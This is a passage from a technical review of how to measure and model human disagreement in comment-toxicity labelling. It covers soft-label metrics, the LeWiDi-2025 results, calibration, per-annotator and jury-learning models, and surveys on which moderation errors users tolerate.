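The Manhattan distance has its own drawback when panels are small. If 30% of a large pool would call a comment toxic, the best prediction is 30%. But if the test set has five annotators per comment, a model gets the lowest expected Manhattan distance by predicting 20%, because the median panel has one "toxic" vote in five. With one annotator per comment, the model does best by predicting 0%, which is the majority vote again. Expected cross-entropy is lowest at the true 30% however small the panel is. The K-L divergence keeps this advantage and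 subtracts the minimum so that a perfect match scores zero, but it can still become infinite.

For ordered scales, the organisers used the *Wasserstein distance*, which also counts how far the misplaced share of votes would have to move. In one of the competition's examples, four annotators rate the sarcasm of replying "hi" to "hi!" as 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. Suppose two models correctly put half the votes on 1 and a quarter on 2, but one puts the last quarter on 4 instead of 3, and the other puts it on 6. Both have a Manhattan distance of .5. The Wasserstein distance is .25 × 1 = .25 for the first and .25 × 3 = .75 for the second.

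Precision and recall also have soft versions. Harju and Mesaros (2023), in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall*, add up the smaller of the predicted and actual shares for each item. Dividing this total by the sum of the predicted shares gives soft precision, and dividing it by the sum of the actual shares gives soft recall. The three comments from the theory section have toxic shares of .1, .4 and .8. If a model predicts .2, .4 and .6, the total is .1 + .4 + .6, or 1.1, so soft precision is 1.1 / 1.2 (92%) and soft recall is 1.1 / 1.3 (85%). Ordinary precision and recall would both be 100%, because the predicted and actual shares are on the same side of .5 for all three comments.

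Rounding to yes or no can also make a good model score very badly. In one of Harju and Mesaros's examples, all the shares lie near .5 and the predictions fall just on the wrong side of it, so ordinary F1 is 0 while soft F1 is .84. In the sound-recognition contest they studied, rounding left so few positive cases for six of the 17 kinds of sound that the organisers dropped them from the evaluation.

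Kurniawan and colleagues tested which scores match people's preferences. They showed practising lawyers descriptions of legal problems, each with two sets of label shares, one from other lawyers and one from a model, and asked which set was more accurate. Across 25 combinations of model and training method, how often lawyers chose the model's version correlated at .61 with soft F1, .44 with ordinary F1 and .69 with a score based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of the K-L divergence. They nevertheless described soft F1 as the best-correlated score in the 2025 version of their paper, and as only one of the best in the final version. With one dataset and 25 points, the ranking of the top two scores is uncertain.

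### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

Fifteen teams submitted predictions to the 2025 edition of LeWiDi ("Learning With Disagreements"), which had two tasks: predicting the label shares for each item and predicting each annotator's own answer. The next section covers the second task, although the three best teams overall on label shares built their predictions from individual answers.

The organisers supplied four datasets:

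- **Sarcasm:** 7,036 replies to described situations, each rated from 1 to 6 by four to six people.
- **Irony:** 18,778 replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, with about five yes-or-no answers each.
- **Paraphrase:** 500 pairs of questions, which the same four people rated from −5 to 5 according to how close they were in meaning.
- **Entailment:** the 500 sentence pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used to separate errors from real disagreement, with the labels from before the self-check.

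None of these datasets covers toxicity, but irony is closely related, since a reader who misses it may take a joke for an insult. The table compares the best result on each dataset with two simple baselines. One guesses at random, and the other gives every item the most common set of shares in the training data.

| Dataset | Distance | Random | Most common shares | Best team | Reduction from the second baseline |
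|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Wasserstein | 1.543 | 1.170 | .746 | 36% |
| Irony | Manhattan | .687 | .518 | .422 | 19% |
| Paraphrase | Wasserstein | 3.350 | 3.231 | .983 | 70% |
| Entailment | Manhattan, averaged over labels | .676 | .595 | .233 | 61% |

The team Opt-ICL had the lowest distance on the sarcasm and irony datasets. It trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets rich in disagreement, then on the competition's own data, and gave the model examples of each annotator's earlier answers. On irony, it was statistically tied with PromotionGo, which trained a smaller model to minimise the Manhattan distance directly. The team twinhter did best on the other two datasets with another small model, though the differences from the runners-up were not significant.

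The large reductions on paraphrase and entailment are probably weak evidence about comment filters. Only four people annotated each of those datasets, and all four also appear in the training data. They wrote an explanation for every answer, and the best systems used those explanations as input. A filter has to judge a new comment before anyone has explained their view of it.

Irony is the more realistic test, and the improvement there was small. With two labels, a Manhattan distance of .422 means the predicted share of "ironic" answers was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Two teams did worse than the baseline. But the panels were small, so even a perfect model would have had a large error. If 30% of a large pool would call a reply ironic, a prediction of 30% will differ from the share in a panel of five by 17 points on average. The error would be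 smaller on replies that nearly everyone reads the same way, so 17 points isn't the minimum for the whole dataset, but some of the 21-point error must be sampling noise.

The ranking of systems also depends on which score is used. In *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) compared five models of annotators on these datasets, using the competition's scores and others, and found that no model was consistently best.

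### Calibration when people disagree

Developers often check a model's probabilities by measuring its *calibration*. When a model is calibrated in the usual sense, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), developers group predictions into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions.

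"Correct" here means matching the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes ECE misleading for disputed items. A model that predicted the shares for the three comments perfectly would give its preferred labels probabilities of .9, .6 and .8. Those labels match the majority every time, so its accuracy is 100% and the gaps are .1, .4 and .2. Although its forecast is perfect, its ECE is .233, equal to the 23.3% disagreement that the majority oracle can't avoid.

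Baan and colleagues showed this on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset of items selected for borderline agreement, with 100 votes on each. Here the distance from the human shares is half the Manhattan distance.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average distance from the human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a standard language model | 74% | .14 | .26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 74% | .03 | .22 |
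| The human shares themselves | 100% | .25 | 0 |

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, which makes every prediction more or less confident without changing which label scores highest. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to almost zero but hardly improved the fit to the share of people who chose each label. It left fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

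Inoshita and Ueno found that improving calibration can worsen the fit to the annotators' shares. When they averaged 30 versions of a soft-trained classifier, temperature scaling cut the ECE from .19 to .08 but moved the predictions further from the shares, increasing the divergence from .49 to .53. For the standard soft-trained classifiers, temperature scaling improved the fit to the shares and, in most cases, the ECE.

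ECE, the usual measure, is still useful to a moderator who wants to know whether the filter's confidence is a reliable guide to how likely it is to match the majority. But it is a mistake to read that confidence as the share of people who would agree. Baan and colleagues recommend measuring how far the model's probabilities are from the human shares on each item, which requires enough votes per item to estimate those shares.

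### A forecast is not a decision

Gordon and colleagues object that even a site with a perfect forecast for comment B must either keep or remove it, and either choice goes against the wishes of at least 40% of annotators. The experiments above support this objection. On politeness, soft labels improved the predicted shares by 16% but left accuracy unchanged. If a site acts only on the most likely label, much of the improvement from soft-label training has no effect on its users.

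A forecast lets the site do something other than act on the most likely label. It could remove comments at a threshold other than 50%, depending on which errors its users mind most. It could also refer some comments to a moderator. If the filter decides A and C automatically and refers B, its automatic decisions agree with annotators 85% of the time instead of 76.7%, but a moderator has to review a third of the comments. Hard labels wouldn't show that B should be referred rather than A, because both would be labelled "not toxic".

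This works only if the model is uncertain about the right comments. Pavlovic and colleagues found that soft labels help with that. Late in training on handwritten digits, the correlation between their best network's confidence and the share of annotators who had said "unsure" was −.70 with soft labels and −.47 with majority labels. The benefit was smaller on emotions. When Inoshita and Ueno used uncertainty to pick out wrong predictions, their method had a ROC AUC of .70, compared with .68 for the standard classifiers. Some of those "wrong" predictions will have been reasonable minority answers, since the test counted anything but the majority label as an error.

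How to handle an uncertain comment also depends on the source of the uncertainty. A prediction of 60% could mean that people are split, or that the model has never seen a comment like this one. Training several versions of the model can help distinguish the two. If every version predicts about 60%, the comment probably divides people. If half predict 20% and half predict 100%, the average is the same, but the versions disagree because they had too little relevant training data, and more might bring them into agreement.

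When people really are split, the forecast doesn't show why. Sometimes they lack information, as some of the physicians in the HealthBench study did. Asking for context, or referring the comment to someone who has it, could then produce a decision that more people accept. But if annotators saw the whole thread and still disagreed about whether mild sarcasm is toxic, the moderator can only add another opinion, and the decision will go against at least as many people as the filter's would have.

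## Modelling experiments: predicting individuals and choosing whose judgement counts

A prediction that 60% of annotators would call a comment toxic doesn't show who those annotators are. If they are mostly outsiders, and the other 40% are the people the comment was written for, a site may prefer to follow the judgement of the 40%. To do that, it needs predictions for particular people or groups and a rule for combining them.

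### One output per annotator

Majority voting can make training labels contradict each other. Suppose two comments contain the same phrase but go to different panels, one that mostly finds the phrase offensive and one that mostly doesn't. The comments get opposite labels even if every annotator was consistent. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, proposed training on each annotator's own answers and taking the vote only at the end.

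Their model uses BERT, a standard language model, as a shared text encoder that turns each comment into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator has a small output layer, or *head*, which uses those numbers to predict that person's label. Each label in the training data adjusts both the head of the annotator who gave it and the shared encoder, so every head benefits from everyone's labels. For a new comment, the model predicts every annotator's label and takes the majority.

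Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, about three per post. The scores below compare predictions with the majority label.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | .495 | .688 | .573 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | .640 | .461 | .535 | 158.4 minutes |
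| Shared encoder, one head per annotator | .590 | .600 | .595 | 22.3 minutes |

The shared model gained about two points of F1 with little extra computing time. Separate models did worst, probably because each learned from only one person's labels. The shared model and the majority-trained model classified 1,945 posts differently, and the shared model matched the majority label on 65% of these. Most of those matches were posts that the majority-trained model had wrongly flagged, many of which contained slurs or the names of social groups. But the shared model also missed more hateful posts, so some of its gain in F1 may come from a better balance between false alarms and misses, which a different threshold might also have achieved.

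The model's heads, one per person, predicted individual answers with an F1 of .632. Davani and colleagues didn't score the majority-trained model on those answers, so we can't tell how much the heads improved predictions for individuals. The spread of the predicted votes tracked real disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty. But a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, so a site that only wants to know which comments are contested doesn't need a head for each person.

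The results were weaker on Reddit comments that 82 annotators had labelled for emotions, where the heads beat majority-label training on only two of six emotions. Each emotion appeared in only 1.6% to 4% of answers on average, and some annotators had never used a given label in the training data, so their heads had no positive examples. After Davani and colleagues removed everyone with 1,000 labels or fewer, the heads did better on four of the six, although the ranges of scores still overlapped. Crowdsourced toxicity data rarely include close to 1,000 labels per person.

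### How jury learning works

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a much sparser dataset. It held 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most of the 17,280 annotators had rated only 20 comments.

Twenty answers are too few to train a separate head, but a recommender system can supplement them with the answers of similar annotators, as in the disagreement deconvolution. Recommenders usually rely on existing ratings of each item, though, while a filter must judge comments that nobody has rated. Gordon and colleagues therefore joined a recommender to a language model. The combined model has three inputs:

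- a numerical representation of the comment, from BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets
- a representation of the annotator, learned from that person's ratings
- representations of the annotator's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation, learned from all their members' ratings

A recommender called a Deep & Cross Network combines them. One part multiplies inputs together, so a mention of religion, for example, can affect the predictions for religious and non-religious annotators differently. The other part is an ordinary neural network that can pick up less obvious patterns. Gordon and colleagues first trained the language model and the recommender together, then froze the language model and continued training the rest. They froze it because such models soon start to memorise their training data.

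Whoever runs the filter chooses the jury, and the system reaches a verdict as follows:

1. The operator describes who should fill each seat, usually on a jury of 12. A description can be broad ("a woman") or narrow ("a Black, politically independent woman").
2. The system draws annotators at random who fit those descriptions.
3. It predicts each juror's rating of the comment and averages the ratings.
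4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new draws, 100 times in the published study.
5. It takes the median of the 100 averages. If the median is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"), the comment counts as toxic.

This *median of means* limits the damage if the model is badly wrong about a few jurors, but not if it is wrong about most of them in the same way. The proportion of juries on each side of the threshold also shows how much the verdict depends on which jurors were drawn. An operator can change the make-up of the jury to suit the subject, for instance by adding women for comments about sexual harassment.

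### One comment, two juries

Suppose a gay man greets his friends online with a reclaimed slur. The model predicts an average rating of 0.4 from LGBTQ+ annotators and 1.4 from everyone else.

| Jury | LGBTQ+ seats | Other seats | Expected average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10 | (2 × .4 + 10 × 1.4) / 12 = 1.23 | Toxic |
| Second | 6 | 6 | (6 × .4 + 6 × 1.4) / 12 = .90 | Not toxic |

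Jurors within each group differ. In one draw for the second jury, the model might predict ratings of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4 for the LGBTQ+ jurors, and 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2 for the others. This jury averages 0.90, although one LGBTQ+ juror is predicted to find the greeting more offensive than half of the others do. A different draw might average 1.05. If 70 of the 100 juries average less than 1, the median of those averages is also less than 1, and the site keeps the comment.

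The system can also search for the smallest change of jury that would reverse a decision. The first jury's ratings add up to 14.8, and the total must fall below 12, an average of 1 per juror, for the verdict to change. Replacing one of the other jurors with an LGBTQ+ juror lowers the total by 1. Two replacements leave the average at 1.07 and three lower it to .98, so the search returns a jury of five LGBTQ+ jurors and seven others.

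With more groups, the answer depends on the definition of "smallest". Gordon and colleagues square the change in each group's number of seats and minimise the sum. Moving two seats from one group to another gives a sum of 2² + 2², or 8, while moving one seat within each of three separate pairs of groups gives 6. The system may therefore select several small changes over a larger shift between two groups, even if more seats move in total. Someone whose post has disappeared can see from the result how far the decision depended on who was on the jury.

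### How accurate the predictions were

Gordon and colleagues compared jury learning with a standard classifier that used the same language model but made one prediction per comment. The table gives the average error in points on the 0-to-4 scale.

| What the models had to predict | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings, whole test set | .90 | .61 |
| Individual ratings, for jurors on juries that moderators designed | 1.05 | .62 |
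| Average rating from ten people | .41 | .27 |

A version of jury learning that used annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of .81 on the whole test set. About two-thirds of the improvement over the standard classifier therefore came from information about individuals. Jury learning also made errors more even across groups. The standard classifier's error was .83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, while jury learning's was .62 and .65.

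The last row covers 550 comments with ten ratings each. Jury learning did better than the standard classifier even though nobody had chosen the ten people to represent anyone in particular. But it had the advantage of predicting the ratings of those ten people specifically, and with so few raters, who they are has a large effect on the average. A site that wants to predict the view of a large, unknown public would not have this advantage, so the fall from .41 to .27 probably overstates what it would gain.

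This test also doesn't show how accurate the verdicts of chosen juries are. Over 100 random draws, differences between individuals largely cancel out, and the median verdict is close to a weighted average of the groups' views. Its accuracy depends mostly on whether the model predicts each group's average correctly, and those predictions could be wrong even if the errors for individuals are small. A direct test would recruit people to fill the chosen jury seats, ask them to rate new comments and compare their average rating with the predicted verdict.

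### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators, nearly all of whom worked on the chat platform Discord, to design a jury for an imaginary social media site. Each saw a sample of comments and filled 12 seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The jury analysis covers 16 moderators, because the other two used "Other" to mean "anyone".

The annotators who produced the original labels were 74% White. The moderators gave non-White jurors about three-quarters of the seats, 2.9 times their share in the data, and gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times their share. Thirteen moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness as a reason, and ten said they prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

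On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve contested comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose classification changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

The moderators' choices may not explain all of the reversals, because the comparison changed the model as well as the mix of jurors. A jury with the same make-up as the original annotators might also have reversed some decisions. Running jury learning with that make-up would separate the two effects.

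The study also doesn't show whether any community preferred the new decisions, because the site was imaginary and had no users to experience them. Gordon and colleagues did survey people about the legitimacy of jury learning as a procedure, but someone can approve of a procedure and still dislike its decisions. Researchers could show members of a real community the comments on which the two systems differed and ask which decisions they would accept, without revealing which system made each one.

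### Past labels or demographics?

The second task in the LeWiDi-2025 competition was to predict each annotator's answer. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the overall winner. For each prediction, its language model received a description of the task, the annotator's demographics, as many of that person's past answers as would fit (about 16 for irony and 35 for paraphrase), and the new item.

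They then removed parts of this input to find out which mattered. The baseline always gives the most common answer. The figures for irony and entailment are error rates. For sarcasm and paraphrase, they are average distances from the right answer, as a share of the scale.

| Dataset | Baseline | Full system | Without demographics | With only one past answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | .316 | .289 | .295 | .305 |
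| Sarcasm | .239 | .156 | .156 | .185 |
| Paraphrase | .362 | .119 | .122 | .216 |
| Entailment | .345 | .270 | .268 | .321 |

Cutting the past answers to one made the predictions worse on every dataset. Removing demographics made a significant difference only on irony, and a tiny one. The sarcasm dataset was a weak test of demographics because the organisers supplied only age and gender, but the irony data also included ethnicity and several other attributes.

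Predicting individuals helped least on irony, the closest of these tasks to toxicity. The winner was wrong 28.9% of the time and the baseline 31.6%, a reduction of about one error in twelve. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, no other team did significantly better than the baseline on irony. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which also prompted language models with people's past answers and had an error rate of 30.0%.

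One team in the competition found that nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model, a version of RoBERTa. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such results in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained the language model Llama 3 to predict individual ratings on five tasks, including offensiveness and the safety of chatbot replies. Some versions received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, some received an arbitrary ID number, and some received both or neither.

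When the test annotators also appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to ID numbers made no difference. When the test annotators were new, neither demographics nor ID numbers helped. If the model had learned how a group tends to rate comments, demographics should have helped with new members of that group too.

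Orlikowski and colleagues then compared annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with those who had a common one. Demographic information improved predictions mainly for annotators with unique combinations. If a dataset includes only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her just as an ID number would. The model had apparently learned how individual annotators rate texts and little about the demographic groups they belong to.

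Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion on toxicity and hate speech. They argue that earlier studies used too few attributes at once, or relied on separate model parts that had too little data from each annotator. Their model combined all the available attributes, including education, politics and sexuality, and reached an F1 of .645 on individual toxicity labels, compared with .543 for a model with one head per annotator and .486 for one trained on majority labels.

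But much of that advantage depends on the text encoder. With RoBERTa, the majority-trained model scored .613 on toxicity and the model with demographics scored .645. On hate speech they scored .702 and .710, a difference well within the variation between runs. Zhang and Çöltekin also split their data by text rather than by person. Their counts imply that about two-thirds of the test annotators for toxicity, and nearly all of those for hate speech, also appeared in the training data. Their combinations of six or more attributes would single out even more people than the four attributes Orlikowski and colleagues used. They could settle the matter by rerunning the comparison on annotators the model had never seen.

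The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found demographics more useful than ID numbers, and *Beyond Consensus* concludes that the effect of group identity depends on the task and is stronger for socially charged tasks. For now, though, a developer who wants to predict someone's judgement should ask that person for a few labels before asking for their race or age.

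Most of a site's users have never labelled anything, so the results for new annotators matter most in practice. LeWiDi-2025 did not test new annotators, because everyone in its test sets had also appeared in training. Sorensen and Choi point out that a system that reads past answers from its prompt could in principle adapt to a new user after a few labels. Such a system would be slow, however. Their unoptimised one took 23.5 hours to make 18,693 predictions on irony, or about 4.5 seconds each. Judging a single comment with a hundred juries of 12 could require up to 1,200 predictions, or an hour and a half at that speed. Jury learning's recommender should take much less computation, since it needs to process the text only once for all the jurors.

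### Stereotyping by group

If demographics predict individuals' opinions so poorly, filling jury seats by race or gender looks like stereotyping. Someone who picks a jury of six women and six men seems to assume that there is a "women's view" of a comment. Inferring a person's opinion from their group's average is an *ecological fallacy*, and a system that gave every woman the same predicted rating would commit it.

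Gordon and colleagues reply that jury learning predicts individuals, draws different members of a group each time and shows where each juror stands within the group. The gap between .81 with group information alone and .61 with individual information supports them, since it shows that the model learns how people differ from their groups. They concede that the final verdict can still hide these differences because it is a single decision.

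A site might also reserve seats for a reason unrelated to prediction. It might want women to decide on comments that harass women because women bear the consequences, whether or not they would vote differently from men. The research on demographics doesn't undermine that reason, but it does suggest that the change may have less effect than the site expects, because giving women more seats won't change the verdict on a comment that women and men would rate about equally.

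### Unusual opinions and thin data

Predicting individuals' judgements should help people whose views a majority vote ignores, but those people are the hardest to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and compared the errors for different annotators in the same dataset. The squared error rose by 2.5% of its maximum possible value for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with others.

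Some of this is unavoidable, because a person who clicks at random will both disagree with others and be impossible to predict. But carelessness can't explain all of it. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people interpret the link between two sentences, also found worse predictions for annotators who rarely agreed with the majority. Two of the annotators it examined clearly favoured the answer "no relation", a simple habit that the model reproduced poorly. On a jury, such errors could give a dissenter a seat but replace their vote with one closer to the majority's.

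Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. That would make annotators easier to predict, but partly by removing the differences the models are meant to capture. A better safeguard is to report errors separately for frequent dissenters, as Gordon and colleagues did for demographic groups.

More surprisingly, Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant sign that annotators with fewer labels were harder to predict. This may still be compatible with the trouble Davani and colleagues had with emotion labels, because Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people within each dataset, and many of their algorithms share information between annotators. They did not test datasets in which everyone has few labels, or models that need enough data to train a separate part for each person.

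One remedy for sparse data is to pool annotators by how they label instead of by demographics. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups people who tend to agree and models each cluster. This predicted better than either majority voting or one model per annotator, and it needed less computing. Clusters also avoid demographic stereotypes, but they are harder to use for choosing a jury, because a site can more easily explain why it gave seats to a demographic group, such as Black users, than why it gave them to a cluster.

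### Privacy

A jury can include LGBTQ+ people only if annotators have disclosed their sexuality. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover such details or link them to other records. The people operators most want to add to a jury are often the easiest to identify, because unusual combinations of attributes work like ID numbers.

Gordon and colleagues propose telling annotators about the risk before they take part, and using *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a system's output. Differential privacy is hard to reconcile with jury learning, which uses each person's ratings to predict that person's judgements. A strict limit on the influence of those ratings would probably push the predictions back towards the average for the person's group.

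Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people can share less data without getting worse predictions. Their study is correlational, so it can't show what would happen if someone withheld labels. If they are right, people who want a personalised filter could keep more of their data private with little loss of accuracy, but withholding data would also do little to stop a model from predicting their opinions.

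### Who picks the jury

A developer who can choose the jury can use that choice to control the outcome. Someone who wants to keep racist comments up could pick jurors who don't object to them, or exclude the people those comments target. A platform could also blame an unpopular decision on "the jury", even though the platform chose the jury's makeup and no juror ever saw the comment.

Gordon and colleagues accept that the method can't prevent this. Their main reply, which they also gave for the disagreement deconvolution, is that the usual method has the same problem less visibly, because a standard classifier's jury is whoever happened to label the data. They recommend that platforms disclose the make-up of their juries and offer a public version of the tool, so that anyone can see how a different jury would decide. They also want stakeholders to be able to object when a jury leaves people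 out, much as a lawyer in an American court can challenge the removal of a juror on grounds such as race. In their view, the organisation that runs the classifier remains responsible for every decision.

Disclosure would let users see the choice, but someone still has to make it. In one of the paper's scenarios, the founder of a news-sharing site invites community members to try different juries and agree on one. That seems the most defensible approach, though the members might disagree about the jury as much as about the comments. Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, which avoids reserving seats for groups.

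Jurors can also be chosen only from the people in the dataset. Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions because too few annotators matched them. A small community may have no members among the annotators, and a jury chosen to represent it would consist of outsiders who share some of its demographics. Since demographics predict little about how a new person will judge a comment, such a community would do better to collect labels from its own members.

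## Surveys and user studies: which errors people will accept

A community that agrees on every label may still reject an accurate filter, because some mistakes bother people more than others. Suppose everyone agrees that 100 of 1,000 comments are insulting and the other 900 are harmless. Two filters that each make 40 mistakes will have the same accuracy, whichever annotator's labels are used to score them.

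| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments removed | 10 | 30 |
| Insults missed | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| F1 | .78 | .82 |
| Total cost if a wrong removal is three times as bad as a missed insult | 60 | 100 |
| Total cost if a missed insult is three times as bad as a wrong removal | 100 | 60 |

The two filters have the same accuracy, and the strict one has the higher F1. But anyone who minds a wrong removal three times as much as a missed insult should prefer the lenient one. They would want a comment removed only if it has more than a 75% chance of being an insult, because at 75% removing it and keeping it are equally bad on average (.25 × 3 = .75 × 1). The usual metrics don't include how much people mind each kind of error, so researchers have to get that information from people.

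### Acceptability of accuracy

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, designed a survey to estimate the weights before anyone builds the system. It describes an application and gives a made-up record of its performance. In one record, the respondent used a clothes dryer ten times in three months. An electricity monitor recognised eight of those uses, and twice reported the dryer when a different appliance was running. Each application has 16 records, which combine four levels of precision with four levels of recall, from 50% to 100%. For each record, respondents rate on a seven-point scale whether they would find the accuracy acceptable, find the system useful and start using it.

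Kay and colleagues then looked for the average of precision and recall that best predicted which records people found acceptable. For the 50 respondents in their first study, it was probably a weighted geometric mean:

score = precision^*α* × recall^(1 − *α*)

An *α* of .5 means people care equally about precision and recall, and a lower value means they care more about recall. Each .01 increase in the score raised by about 20% the odds that someone found the accuracy acceptable. The table applies the fitted weights to two imaginary classifiers that both have an F1 of .72.

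| Application | *α* | Score with precision .9, recall .6 | Score with precision .6, recall .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm that texts the owner | .36 | .69 | .78 |
| Electricity monitor, or tracker that locates colleagues | .49 | .73 | .74 |
| Burglar alarm that calls the police | .53 | .74 | .73 |

The two alarms use the same classifier and differ only in what happens when it detects a stranger. People tolerated more false alarms when the result was a text message than when it was a police visit. The weights are only rough estimates, though. The text alarm had an *α* of .30 in one group of respondents and .42 in the group that also rated the police alarm, and the data are consistent with people weighting precision and recall equally for the police alarm.

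Kay and colleagues' result suggests that people would accept more mistakes from a filter that hides a comment behind a click than from one that deletes it, though the study didn't test comment filters. Users also may not always mind false alarms more than misses. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues with a program that finds meetings in emails. Users rated a version that avoided misses as more accurate than one that avoided false alarms.

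### How bad each moderation error feels

Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, measured how strongly people object to moderation errors. After a pilot with 24 people, they showed 136 social media users 40 tweets and told them what an imaginary platform, SocialNet, had decided about each. Respondents said whether they agreed and how strongly. Half of them used *magnitude estimation*, in which people can answer with any positive number, so someone who objects twice as much can give a number twice as large. The researchers then rescaled each person's numbers so that the largest was 100.

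| SocialNet's decision | Value to respondents |
|---|---|
| Leaves a harmless post alone | +36.32 |
| Ranks a harmless post lower | −16.69 |
| Ranks a hateful post lower | +18.15 |
| Leaves a hateful post alone | −28.08 |
| Refers a post to a moderator, leaving it visible for up to 24 hours | −4.82 |

The paper concludes that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished, although respondents disliked missed hate more than wrongly demoted posts. The conclusion could still be correct, because the choice between two filters depends on how much better the right decision is than the wrong one, and that difference is 53.0 for a harmless post and 46.2 for a hateful one. But each value is based on only eight tweets, so the gap between these two numbers is too small to settle the matter.

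Giving correct decisions a positive value also affects how many posts go to moderators. When Lammerts and colleagues counted these values, the best policy for three hate speech classifiers was to automate nearly every decision. When they set the values to zero, on the grounds that users simply expect correct decisions, the best policy was to refer between 20% and 32% of posts, and at least 98% of tweets from a different dataset on which the classifiers were less accurate. Counting only errors also changed which classifier was best. One with an accuracy of 84.5% delivered more value than two with 85.3%, once moderators took over the uncertain cases.

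These values apply only to posts that SocialNet ranked lower. In the pilot, SocialNet removed the posts instead. Respondents agreed so little that Lammerts and colleagues changed the penalty, partly because removal might be controversial. People would probably mind a wrongly removed post more than a wrongly demoted one, just as a false call to the police is worse than a false text message.

### Agreeing that a comment is toxic but not that it should go

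*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) collected the ratings that Gordon and colleagues later used for jury learning. Kumar and colleagues recruited 17,280 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. These annotators rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and said whether they would want to see each comment and whether any site should allow it. They disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments. That figure is higher than it would be for ordinary traffic, because Kumar and colleagues oversampled comments from the ranges of Perspective scores that had divided people in a pilot.

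Annotators often tolerated comments they considered toxic. Only 37% of the comments they had rated at least slightly toxic were ones they personally didn't want to see. About 30% of annotators would never have removed a comment from a platform, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A filter that predicted everyone's toxicity ratings perfectly would still remove comments that these annotators wanted to keep.

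*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) found a similar gap between groups. When people judged identical comments, the predicted probability of wanting one removed was .39 for Asian participants, .35 for Black participants and .33 for Hispanic participants. Women wanted more comments removed than men did. Yet women and Asian participants didn't perceive more toxicity than the groups they were compared with, so toxicity labels alone would not have shown that they wanted stricter moderation.

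Toxicity ratings also varied with raters' background and experience. The table gives some of the odds ratios that Kumar and colleagues estimated, holding the other characteristics constant. A rating counted as "toxic" if it was at least "moderately toxic".

| Annotator | Compared with | Odds of rating a comment toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
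| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | .78 |

An odds ratio of 1.64 means that if a non-LGBTQ+ annotator has a 20% chance of rating a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ annotator has a 29% chance, which is less than 1.64 times as likely. Men and women did not differ significantly.

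Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targets of abuse empathise with other victims, and that witnessing it makes people less sensitive. The survey can't confirm either explanation. Annotators answered questions about their experiences after rating the comments, so someone who had just called many comments toxic may have been more likely to remember being a target.

### What personal thresholds can fix

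A site could let each reader choose the Perspective score above which it hides comments. Kumar and colleagues report that such personal thresholds raised accuracy by an average of 86% in relative terms, from .37 to .68. That gain depends on a weak baseline. They chose the baseline, a single threshold for everyone, to maximise F1, and as a result it flagged nearly every comment. Its published precision and accuracy imply that flagging nothing would have been right about 65% of the time.

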